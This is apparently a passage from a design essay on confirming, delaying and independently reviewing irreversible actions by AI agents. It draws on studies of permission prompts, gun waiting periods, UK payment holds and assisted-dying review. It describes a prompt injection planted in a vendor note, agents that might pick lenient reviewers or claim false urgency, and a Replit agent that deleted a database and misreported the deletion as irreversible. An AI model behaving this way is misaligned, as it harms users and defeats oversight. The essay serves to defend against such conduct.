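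The study's testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than a manager with a real archive. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw that prompt late may have been people who click through prompts faster anyway. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaces most prompts with its classifier. Even so, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so these problems would have to be very large for ordinary prompts to be reliable.

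It also changes the earlier cost calculation, which assumed that a confirmation step caught half of all mistaken orders and saved 500 per request. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the step would save 136 per request, and the loss at which it breaks even would rise from about 300 to about 1,100. At 5%, it would save only 50.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides less direct evidence for the same conclusion. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Over roughly the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. Reviewing code also takes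 longer than answering a permission prompt.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so warning people about the danger may not be enough. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

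Anthropic's remedy is to let the classifier decide. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had asked for, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated one user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history.

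This is a good reason to use a classifier to stop actions that nobody requested and to reduce the number of prompts. But a classifier cannot approve an action on a person's behalf, because it can only predict from her earlier words whether she would agree. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even an attentive person can approve the wrong thing if the confirmation prompt shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Because of instructions planted in a vendor's note, the agent fills a file called report.csv with the raw rows from the invoices, then requests permission to send the auditor that file. The user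 has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user said must not go out.

The proposed remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, relies on a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own account. When the agent writes a new file, the monitor lists everything the agent drew on as a possible source, even though the agent may not have copied from all of it. Before an important action, the monitor compares the combined effect of the agent's actions with the user's original instructions and classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. If evidence is missing, the monitor classes the action as unknown rather than assuming it is safe.

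The confirmation screen shows the person her original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence stating that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. She can open the recorded events behind that sentence. She decides whether the action is a violation, which suits a deliberative process better than a warning label would.

Hossain and colleagues tested this screen against three others. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each. Each person made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all. The chronological log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organising those facts.

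| Interface | What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The precise details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The original instruction and full history as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence ledger | The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

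Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Organising it around the consequence, as the ledger did, may have helped further, but the study is too small to establish this. After adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People using the ledger decided about five seconds faster than those using the log and answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% against 76.7%), though the difference in comprehension is also uncertain. Both fuller screens took about twice as long as the conventional prompt, and users rated them as considerably more work.

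The ledger didn't help people catch violations that depended on a chain of steps. They approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to convey such a chain and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Half of the requests in the study were bad, a higher share than in ordinary work. These error rates may be too low, because people have less reason to stay alert when bad requests are rare.

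A summary adds a risk because the person relies on whatever produced it. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, so the study doesn't show how many would have noticed a false one. In a separate test without human reviewers, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classed six as unknown. A confidently worded summary that leaves out the raw invoice rows could be worse than no summary, because it gives the reader a reason to stop looking. The links to recorded events help only if people open them. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others, in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also increased their false confidence.

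The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests on two small open models, blocking cut completed violations from 52 to 6 out of 120 runs with Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 7 with Qwen3-8B, while each model finished four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. When part of the record was missing, the rate of finished legitimate tasks fell to 76.7%. Blocking is reasonable while the agent is breaking the user's instructions. If the user then decides that the auditor should have the raw rows after all, she must be able to change the instruction, or the monitor will use her earlier instruction to veto an outcome she now wants.

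### Making a confirmation demand thought

One common device is to make the person type the target's name. Cloudscape recommends this for deleting a single resource and keeps the approve button disabled until the text matches. For several resources, it recommends a warning that lists them. The guideline reports no test of how many mistakes typing prevents. Typing the name rules out a stray click, and it should help someone who has picked the wrong folder, provided the names mean something to them. Copying out "vol-7f3a" would tell them very little. Typing a name doesn't reveal that the backups will also disappear, and someone who deletes ten volumes a day will probably learn to type without thinking.

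The evidence for stating the consequence is better, though still thin. Volunteers who had fuller information gave far fewer unsafe approvals, and a plain statement of the combined effect may have reduced them further. A stricter version would have the manager state the consequence herself, for instance by choosing how many other copies will remain. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that forcing people to think can reduce overreliance on AI advice, but the study did not examine deletion prompts. Any such question should be about facts on the screen, not whether her reasons are good enough, since that would test the wisdom of her choice. If she answers incorrectly, she should see the relevant fact and be able to try again.

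Asking for confirmation less often can also help. Wang and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. They also describe RTBAS, a research system that asks only about risky actions. In controlled experiments it stopped every targeted attack and lost 2% of the agent's usefulness, but Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted it. These results show that fewer prompts need not mean less protection, but not that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands more often early in a session than late, but even early on they missed about five out of six. Reducing the number of prompts would not have fixed that on its own, so the prompts themselves have to be better.

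Batching replaces many prompts with one. Devin asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code, and the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people engage with decisions of this size. But people can miss a harmful item in a long list, and approving a plan to "send the report" would not have covered what report.csv later contained. A batch is safest when its items are alike and the person can remove any of them, so agents should not batch an irreversible deletion with routine edits.

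On this evidence, a designer should first remove prompts for actions that anyone can undo, then put most of the effort into showing the effects of the remaining actions. A requirement to type the name is easy to add for the few worst cases.

### A weak prompt and a good one

Suppose the manager has told the agent to get rid of the old project archive. A weak prompt might look like this:

> Allow this command?
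>
> `storage volume delete vol-7f3a --force`
>
> [Yes] [Yes, and don't ask again] [No]

The manager can't tell from this prompt which archive she is deleting or whether another copy exists. If this is her thirtieth prompt of the morning, she will probably press Yes. The company will then have a record of her consent, although she agreed only to a line of code. The middle button would also let the agent delete other volumes later without asking.

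A good prompt takes longer to read:

> Permanently delete the archive "Projects 2009–2016"?
>
> Your order, Tuesday 10:14: "Get rid of the old project archive."
>
> This deletes 48,210 files and the backups stored with them. Nobody will be able to restore them.
>
> Other copies: none in the company's backup service or cold storage. Employees' computers not checked.
>
> Last opened: 3 September, by the legal department.
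>
> Alternative: encrypted cold storage would also clear the servers and keep the files readable.
>
> Your approval covers this archive once. It lapses if the contents change, or after 14 days.
>
> [Type the archive's name to delete it] [Change what to delete] [Ask a question] [Keep the archive]

If the manager meant a different folder, she may notice from the title and dates, or by comparing her own words with what the agent is about to do. The line about the legal department may be news to her, in which case she can ask what they were looking at, or she may already know that they have finished. The prompt also shows what the software did not check. All of these facts come from the storage system's records, and she answers on a device that the agent does not control.

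At this step, the agent doesn't ask the user why she wants to delete the archive. If she types the name, the step is complete, and the agent should not follow up with "Are you really sure?" A second question would add no information, and if the agent keeps asking until she gives up, it has blocked the deletion.

For the patient, the same step would show her full message and the names of the clinicians who will receive it, and let her change the wording. If typing a confirmation phrase is difficult for her, the step should accept any other deliberate signal she can give reliably, because a confirmation she cannot physically complete would block her decision.

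## Setting an enforced delay

When the manager answers a confirmation prompt, she can use only what she knows and feels at that moment. If she has just quarrelled with the department that uses the archive, she will still be angry ten seconds later. If the lawyers need the files and nobody has told her, careful reading won't help. An enforced delay gives her time to calm down, the lawyers time to tell her they need the files, and colleagues a chance to notice that the order names the wrong folder. It can also help when she approves the prompt by reflex, but it delays every correct order too.

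### What time can add

Much of the evidence on cooling off comes from American gun laws. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) studied laws that make buyers wait, typically two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. These laws don't restrict who may own a gun, so a buyer who still wants the handgun after the wait can have it. The paper gives three reasons the wait might save lives: strong emotions pass, the opportunity to do harm may pass too, and people with a short-lived motive may not bother to buy. To illustrate how brief such emotions can be, it cites a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team unexpectedly loses.

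The researchers collected every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change elsewhere over the same years, and estimated that waiting periods reduce gun homicides by 17%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 28%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly.

The Brady Act, a federal law, provided a second test by imposing a five-day wait on 19 states between 1994 and 1998. The estimated reduction was again 17%, and a local trend in violence is less likely to explain it because these states had not chosen the wait themselves. But this estimate depends on adjusting for the background checks that the Act also required. Without that adjustment, the estimated reduction is about 10% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

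The results for suicide are weaker. The main models show 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but the reduction largely disappears when the model includes economic and demographic controls and allows each state its own long-term trend.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates much smaller effects, with 1% fewer gun homicides and 2% fewer gun suicides from the fifth year after a waiting period takes effect. Its 95% range for homicides runs from 13% fewer to 14% more, which excludes the earlier estimate of 17% fewer. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* concludes from the literature that waiting periods may reduce gun suicides but that evidence of an effect on homicides is limited, which is roughly the opposite of what Luca and colleagues found.

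A wait of a few days may therefore prevent some impulsive acts, but researchers disagree about how many and which kinds. These studies also don't show how often an office manager would withdraw an order to delete files. *Trends and Disparities* reports that waits of two to seven days are most effective. Most of the laws that researchers could study set waits in that range, so this finding provides little evidence about longer ones.

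The Brady Act's five-day wait was also meant to let information arrive, by giving police time to check a gun buyer's background. In November 1998 an instant computerised check replaced the federal wait, and many states then dropped theirs. A state that kept its wait needed another reason, such as giving buyers time to cool off.

### What waiting costs

Some choices are no longer available after a delay. Assisted-dying laws provide the clearest examples, because a dying person may not live to the end of the waiting period. These laws are separate from the right to refuse treatment, which the patient in the running example is using, but they show how a fixed delay affects people with little time left.

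*Opening Statement* (Jeanne, 2023), testimony to the Irish parliament by Oregon's deputy state health officer, describes the process under the state's Death with Dignity Act. A patient makes two spoken requests 15 days apart and then a written request before two witnesses. Since 2020, the law has exempted patients from the wait if they are expected to live fewer than 15 days after the first request. The *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (Oregon Health Authority, 2026) reports that 193 people received this exemption in 2025, or 30% of the 637 who completed the legal process.

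Oregon Right to Life, which opposes the law, says the share rose from 20% in 2020 to 29% in 2024 and sees this as a weakening of the safeguard. The rise could also mean that more patients ask late, or that more doctors know about the exemption. A 2025 bill would have shortened the wait for everyone, at first to 48 hours. Death with Dignity, a group that campaigns for such laws, describes the proposal as a cut from 15 days to seven and says it did not pass.

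Oregon's figures cover only people who completed the process, so they can't show how many others died or lost capacity during the wait. Canada's figures include everyone who requests an assisted death. In 2021 the Canadian parliament passed Bill C-7, which removed a ten-day reflection period for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable and set a minimum of 90 days for assessing other applicants.

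Health Canada's *Sixth Annual Report on Medical Assistance in Dying in Canada* (2025) contains the official figures for 2024. CKPG Today (2025), citing that report, says 16,499 people received an assisted death, 4,017 died before they could, and 1,327 were ineligible. Zeale's *16,499 people killed by Canada's euthanasia program in 2024, government report finds*, from an outlet hostile to the programme, adds that 692 people withdrew and that there were 22,535 requests in all, which matches the sum of the four categories. About 18% of those who asked therefore died before they could receive an assisted death, and 3% withdrew. In 2023, the shares were 15% and 2.5%, based on figures in Daily Hive (2024).

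The figures show that any process that takes time, even without a set delay, will come too late for some people in this position. The 18% does not measure the harm done by a legal waiting period, because it includes people who died at any stage after asking, and most applicants no longer faced a fixed wait. The four categories also don't show how many people lost capacity.

### When a delay becomes a veto

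A simple model shows how quickly the losses build up. Suppose an opportunity is equally likely to disappear on any day that it still exists, and half of all such opportunities have gone after *m* days. A wait of *t* days then loses the opportunity with probability

*P* = 1 − 0.5^(*t* / *m*)

If the median time before people lose the chance to act on their choice is 30 days, about 15% lose it during a 7-day wait and about 29% during a 15-day wait. (The second figure is close to Oregon's 30% only by coincidence, because Oregon's figure counts people whom the state exempted from the wait.) The procedure did not formally refuse these people's valid choices, but the result for them is the same as a refusal.

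The benefit of waiting, however, grows more slowly each day. Suppose again that 2% of orders are mistaken, and that half of the remaining undetected mistakes are found each day. The table shows what happens to 100 orders.

| Wait | Mistaken orders caught (of 2) | Valid choices lost (of 98), median 30 days | Valid choices lost (of 98), median one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.50 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
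| 7 days | 1.98 | 14.6 | 1.3 |
| 15 days | 2.00 | 28.7 | 2.8 |

Almost all the mistakes surface in the first week, while valid choices continue to be lost at nearly the same pace. When the median is 30 days, extending the wait from 7 days to 15 loses another 14 valid choices and catches fewer than 0.02 additional mistakes. These rates are invented, and some mistakes surface slowly, but a designer who wants a long delay should still be able to say what is likely to surface in the second week that would not surface in the first.

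Averages also don't show whom a delay harms. A fifteen-day wait barely affects someone with a year to live, but is close to a prohibition for someone with ten days. Oregon's exemption addresses this because it depends on how long the person has left. Shortening the wait for everyone would help the same patients, but would also give less time to deliberate to people who have time to wait.

A short delay can also become a veto if the clock restarts whenever someone raises a concern, or if nobody has to act when it runs out. In September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down a ban on buying handguns directly across state lines. Street (2026), in *The U.S. Fifth Circuit Holds Federal Interstate Handgun Purchase Bans Are Unconstitutional*, reports that the majority distinguished the ban from a background-check delay of ten business days, which ends automatically by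 law. An agent's delay likewise needs to end on a fixed date, without anyone's permission.

### Choosing the settings

The UK's rules on suspicious payments are a useful model because they limit the institution that imposes the delay. Since October 2024, a bank has been able to hold certain payments if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, explains the conditions. The bank must establish its grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order, and it can't treat a payment as suspicious only because it is unusual. It may hold the payment only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to pay. It must end the hold by the close of the fourth business day after it receives the order, or earlier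 if it has decided.

The length of a delay should likewise depend on what somebody expects to learn. In the archive case, the manager may need a reply from the legal department and a search of employees' computers for other copies. If both normally take two working days, the delay should be two working days. When the answers come back early, the system can delete the archive early. A delay meant to let an impulse fade needs a fixed length, because the system receives no signal when the manager has calmed down. The gun studies suggest that this delay should be days at most.

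The delay should start when the person makes the request and run while the other steps take place. If a reviewer takes a day and a two-day delay begins only afterwards, the manager waits three days instead of two. A change to the order should restart the delay only if it adds something. If she removes a folder from the list, the time already elapsed still counts for the remaining files, but it doesn't count for a folder she adds.

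Withdrawal should take one action and require no reason. The manager should be able to do this from her phone, without going through the agent. Colleagues should receive notice of the pending deletion and be able to reply to her. But if any colleague could cancel the deletion, each of them would have a veto over her decision.

A notice at the start should give the date of execution and the way to withdraw. One reminder shortly before the end is useful if the delay has been long enough for the manager to forget, and it should report anything that has changed. Daily reminders would only put pressure on her. British banks have more freedom to persuade, since under the FCA's guidance the rules don't prevent them from trying to deter a customer from making the payment by another means. Banks had asked for this because a customer who has come to trust a fraudster may use a different bank. Persuasion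 is easier to defend when someone may be deceiving the customer than when an informed manager wants her own files deleted.

Somebody must be able to shorten the delay when waiting would do serious harm. The lack of such a power can count against a rule, as it did with New Mexico's seven-day wait for guns, enacted in 2024. An appeals court ruled against the law, objecting that buyers had to wait however urgent their need and however much danger they faced (excerpted in Reason, 2025). A dissent from a later order in the Tenth Circuit's *Ortega v. Grisham* (2025) notes that the law had several exceptions, but by the majority's account none covered personal danger. The appeals court sent the case back for a lower court to issue a preliminary injunction and settle its scope (New Mexico Department of Justice, *Attorney General Guidance*, 2026).

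Another appeals court reached the opposite result in April 2026. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *First Circuit Upholds 72-Hour Waiting Period Law* (2026) reports that the judges unanimously found Maine's three-day wait likely constitutional. According to the Piscataquis Observer, they called it a "modest delay", no longer than the maximum for a federal background check. Bloomberg Government's *US Law Week April 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026) reports that the courts disagreed on whether the text of the Second Amendment covers the conduct that a waiting period restricts. The difference in length and the missing exception therefore do not fully explain the opposite results. The *Beckwith Petition* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to review the Maine ruling.

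At the end of the delay, the system can act automatically, require the person to ask again, or let someone else decide. Automatic execution suits the archive because the manager has already approved the deletion, so the system isn't treating her silence during the wait as consent. Oregon requires the patient to repeat the request, which gives better evidence of a settled wish but excludes anyone who can no longer make it. To address this problem, Canada changed its rules in 2021 to let some people at risk of losing capacity waive the final consent in advance.

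A British bank that has delayed a payment may still refuse it when the delay ends, under the same conditions that applied before the new rules. An agent's procedure should leave out this power to refuse, except on the narrow grounds fixed beforehand.

The UK rules also require the bank to reimburse interest and charges that result directly from the hold, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. The bank need not cover wider losses, such as an investment the customer could no longer make in time. Banks therefore have a reason to finish quickly when a bill is due, but little reason to hurry when a customer might miss an opportunity. The guidance includes no data on how much fraud the holds prevent or how many legitimate payments they delay, although the FCA expects banks to record the length, grounds and outcome of each hold.

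### Deletions, messages and payments

An agent can use the same mechanism for several kinds of irreversible action, but the length of the wait should depend on its purpose, which differs for each kind. The lengths in this table are starting points that a company should adjust once it knows how quickly it discovers its mistakes.

| Action | What may come to light | Length | During the wait | At the end |
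|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the archive | Someone still needs the files | Two working days | Files offline but recoverable | Storage system deletes them |
| Sending a message to an outsider | Wrong recipient or attachment | A few minutes | Sender can edit or withdraw | Mail system sends it |
| Paying a new recipient | False account details | Until someone has checked them, four business days at most | Money stays in the account | Bank pays unless the manager has withdrawn |

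For a deletion, taking the files offline immediately matters as much as the length of the delay. If the files stay available until they are deleted, the people who depend on them won't notice until it is too late. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes. But if someone opens the files only once a year, two days offline may pass without complaint. In that case, notifying the last few people who opened them will probably help more than a longer delay. If the company is deleting data to meet a legal deadline, the delay must end before that deadline.

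Delayed sending catches a narrower set of errors. People often notice a wrong address just after they press send, and a hold of a few minutes lets them correct it. A longer hold helps only if someone else will look at the message. The agent should have no way to release the message early.

Some firms warned the FCA that when a bank holds a payment, the merchant may assume it has been cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. An agent might similarly conclude that a held payment had failed and pay again. The bank or payment system should therefore report the payment as held, and the checking software should block a second payment for the same invoice. Larger companies can agree with their bank that the statutory delay will not apply to them. Those that do so and let an agent pay their bills may want to set their own hold.

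An agent can misuse the exception for urgent cases, for example by treating its own deadline as an emergency or repeating a claim of urgency from a fraudulent email. The agent should be able to request a shorter delay, but only a person should be able to grant it, on a device the agent does not control. In its request, the agent should name the event that makes waiting harmful, show where that information came from, and give the time by which someone must answer. If the recipient of a payment has been pressing someone to hurry, that person should not be the one who grants the exception.

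An exception to the delay is of little use if nobody is available to grant it. The FCA considers that banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, and a company should have someone on call for the same reason. It also has to decide beforehand what happens if nobody answers. When there is evidence that a third party is deceiving the payer, the hold should continue to its normal limit. When the delay protects only the person who made the choice, and every other step is complete, the action should go ahead before the opportunity disappears, so that she doesn't lose it just because nobody answered.

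The patient's message to her doctors should wait only a minute or two, which is enough time for her to correct a name or take back something she sent by accident. The doctors can't begin their own checks until they hear from her, so a seven-day hold to make sure she meant it would only delay those checks by a week.

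## Referring the decision to an independent person

An enforced delay gives colleagues time to object to an order, but it doesn't require anyone to look at the order. The manager also can't reliably tell on her own whether someone has deceived her, or whether she has the authority she thinks she has. If such a mistake would be disastrous, the procedure can require another person to confirm that the decision is valid before the agent carries it out.

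### What makes a reviewer independent

The reviewer should have no stake in the decision. This rules out both the head of IT, whose budget pays for storing the archive, and a researcher who hopes to use it. The reviewer should not work under the manager who gave the order, because objecting is risky for a subordinate. The agent should not pick the reviewer either. An agent that has learned who approves fastest could send every request to that person, and one inclined to keep files could choose whoever objects most. A rota or an outside office can select the reviewer instead.

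New Zealand's assisted-dying law, the *End of Life Choice Act 2019*, meets most of these conditions. A doctor who finds a patient eligible must get a second opinion from a doctor independent of both the patient and the first doctor. The first doctor gets the name from an outside body, the SCENZ Group, which keeps a list of willing practitioners. The second doctor must read the patient's files and examine the patient, rather than just endorse the first doctor's notes.

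A reviewer of an agent's action needs direct access to the evidence. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* describes an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased a live database in July 2025. The agent reported that the deletion was irreversible, but restoring the database worked. A reviewer who had only the agent's account would have wrongly believed that the data was permanently lost.

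Giving the reviewer a record of everything the agent did also works poorly. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but consequential errors when they checked a long display of an agent's steps interleaved with summaries. For the archive, a better file would contain a few factual claims, each linked to an original record: the storage system's list of files, the manager's order or the company's retention rules.

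### What the reviewer should ask

The reviewer decides whether the manager or the patient made the decision validly. For a person's own choice, the reviewer checks that the request came from her, that she had the relevant information, that nobody coerced or deceived her, and that she has the capacity to decide. The New Zealand Parliament defined capacity in a way a reviewer can test. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision in some way.

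For the archive, the reviewer also checks that the manager has authority over these particular files and that none of the narrow grounds for refusal applies, such as a court order to preserve them. The reviewer does not consider whether somebody might want the files in ten years.

A reviewer asking these questions can easily start judging whether the choice is a good one. Suppose the patient prefers two weeks at home to another year on a ventilator. A reviewer who would choose the year may feel that the patient can't have weighed the information, and record a lack of capacity. That finding is supposed to be about her mind, but the only evidence for it is her choice. One test is whether the reviewer would have reached the same finding, on the same evidence, if the patient had chosen to continue treatment. Feinberg's rising standard lets the reviewer ask for more evidence when more is at stake,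 but the extra evidence has to concern how the patient decided, for instance whether she can explain in her own words what will happen when the ventilator stops.

Requiring written reasons makes it harder for the reviewer to drift from checking the process to judging the outcome. The reviewer can fill in a form that lists the permitted questions and, when refusing, must state which one failed, the evidence, and what would fix it. An objection such as "The archive might be useful" doesn't fit any of the permitted questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement. Otherwise, approving a request takes less work than questioning it.

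Someone whose request fails should also be able to appeal, but only once. In a British committee debate on assisted dying, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Twentieth sitting)* (2025), one member supported a single second opinion but opposed "doctor shopping". If each reviewer misses 30% of invalid requests, a person who can try five reviewers has an 83% chance of getting an invalid request through (1 − 0.7⁵). Even one fresh attempt raises the chance from 30% to 51%. The reviewer on appeal should therefore start from the written ground for refusal and check whether the evidence supports it. If the ground was that the manager lacked authority, she can produce the document that grants it.

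### Second assessors in assisted-dying laws

Assisted-dying laws provide unusually good data on second reviewers, although the doctors certify more than the validity of the patient's choice. In New Zealand, both doctors must conclude that the applicant is an adult citizen or permanent resident, has a terminal illness likely to cause death within six months, is in advanced and irreversible physical decline, is suffering unbearably, and is competent to decide. The medical criteria limit who may use the law, and a patient who refuses treatment doesn't have to meet them. A designer should therefore copy the use of a second reviewer but leave out most of these requirements.

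If either doctor is unsure whether the applicant is competent, a psychiatrist reads the files, examines the applicant and decides. If the second doctor finds the applicant ineligible for another reason, the application can't go ahead, and that doctor must explain why to the applicant and the first doctor.

A ministry official, the Registrar, then checks that everyone followed the required steps. This check is closer to what an agent's reviewer should do. According to the Ministry of Health's *Registrar (assisted dying) Annual Report to the Minister of Health* (2026), the Registrar found six applications non-compliant in the year to March 2026. In April 2025 a care facility raised concerns about the competence of a person who was having an assisted death there. The facility could not stop the person, but its complaint led the Registrar to review the application. The Registrar confirmed that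 the application complied and closed the complaint.

The Voluntary Assisted Dying Board's *Voluntary Assisted Dying in Western Australia Annual Report 2024–25* gives comparable figures for a similar two-doctor system.

| Place and year | Refused by first assessor | Refused by second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, April 2025 to March 2026 | 177 of 1,106 (16.0%) | 39 of 832 (4.7%) |
| Western Australia, 2024–25 | 106 of 878 (12.1%) | 12 of 722 (1.7%) |

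Second assessors see only the applicants the first assessor let through, so their refusal rate should be lower. As with approval rates for permission prompts, the totals can't show whether second assessors reviewed a case carefully before agreeing.

The reasons for refusal are more informative. In New Zealand, 22 of the second assessors' 39 refusals were for lack of competence, compared with 12 of the first assessors' 177. The second doctor may have noticed what the first had missed, but some applicants probably deteriorated between the two assessments, and the first doctor may have passed on doubts about others. In Western Australia, six first assessments failed on capacity and one on voluntariness, while 94 failed on life expectancy. New Zealand identified no case of suspected pressure during the year, which is reassuring only if the doctors would have recognised it.

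New Zealand's psychiatrists completed 16 assessments and found one person not competent. A rule that treated a doctor's doubt as a refusal would have stopped about 15 people whom a specialist apparently considered competent. But the two groups of doctors recorded 34 findings of incompetence, so more than half of those can't have gone to a psychiatrist that year. Some of these applicants may have been plainly confused or barely conscious. Still, a reviewer who dislikes a choice will find incapacity the easiest reason to write down, so findings of incapacity are the best place for an automatic second look.

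The suffering criterion has a similar weakness. A doctor has to certify that nobody can relieve the applicant's suffering "in a manner that the person considers tolerable", even though this depends on the applicant's own view. First assessors cited the criterion in 65 of their 165 findings of ineligibility. Many of those applicants must also have failed another criterion, and some may have called their suffering bearable. But a doctor who thinks an applicant should accept more pain relief could still use the criterion to insist on it.

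The pool of reviewers can also become small. In Western Australia, ten doctors carried out 51.2% of the second assessments, and six carried out 50.9% of the first. Doctors who regularly deal with each other on the same kind of case can come to share assumptions, even if they satisfy every formal rule of independence. The figures don't show whether this has happened.

### Two people checking a biometric match

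Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to identify a person from biometric data, such as a face, may not act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it (quoted by Blue Note Logic). The recital at artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

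The two people check whether the match is correct, but they are not asked to approve what the organisation plans to do with it. An agent's reviewer should have the same limited task. "Separately" also suggests that each person makes the comparison, so a countersignature would not be enough. But both start from a match that the system has proposed, and the paragraph does not require that either person come from outside the organisation, that neither work under the other, or that the second not know the first one's answer. A designer who applies the rule to deletions would have to add these requirements.

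No organisation has to comply yet. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

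### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of invalid requests. If their mistakes are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of invalid requests get past both. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the requests that the first one missed, 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% get past both. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is 30% in both cases, so testing them separately won't reveal the difference. The company has to check whether they miss the same requests.

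In the archive example, 2% of orders are mistaken and each mistaken order loses 50,000. With one reviewer who misses 30% of the mistakes, the expected loss is 300 per order. Adding an independent second reviewer with the same miss rate cuts that to 90. A second reviewer who tends to miss the same mistakes as the first, and so catches only 30% of those the first missed, cuts it only to 210. If each further reviewer also misses 70% of the mistakes that remain, it takes five reviewers in total to do better than two independent ones.

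A second reviewer also blocks more valid requests. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of them, and either can stop the action, nearly 10% of valid requests fail. The company could send split decisions to a third, equally accurate reviewer. Assuming independence again, wrongful refusals then fall to about 0.7%, but 21.6% of invalid requests get through, up from 9%. A third reviewer helps most when they are better at settling the specific doubt. New Zealand, for example, uses a psychiatrist for questions of competence, and a company could similarly send a doubt about the manager's authority to whoever keeps the register of delegated powers.

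Reviewers share mistakes partly because they see each other's answers. In the British debate, the same member argued that an independent doctor should not have the earlier assessment to hand, since it might affect the new one. Some experimental evidence supports this. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice made people's judgments worse whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Hiding the earlier assessment doesn't solve the problem completely. In New Zealand, the first doctor asks for a second opinion only after finding the applicant eligible, or eligible if competent, so the second doctor can guess the first's answer from being asked. Having both reviewers start at the same time avoids this, but some second reviews will then turn out to be unnecessary because the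 first reviewer refuses.

### Following an AI's recommendation

An AI system that prepares the file and recommends an answer can lead every reviewer to make the same mistake. How often people follow such recommendations varies widely between studies.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an experiment on something close to a validity review. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded. Before issuing one, the court has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In the study, 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven of these requirements. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with citations to the original filings. The assisted students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They followed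 some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

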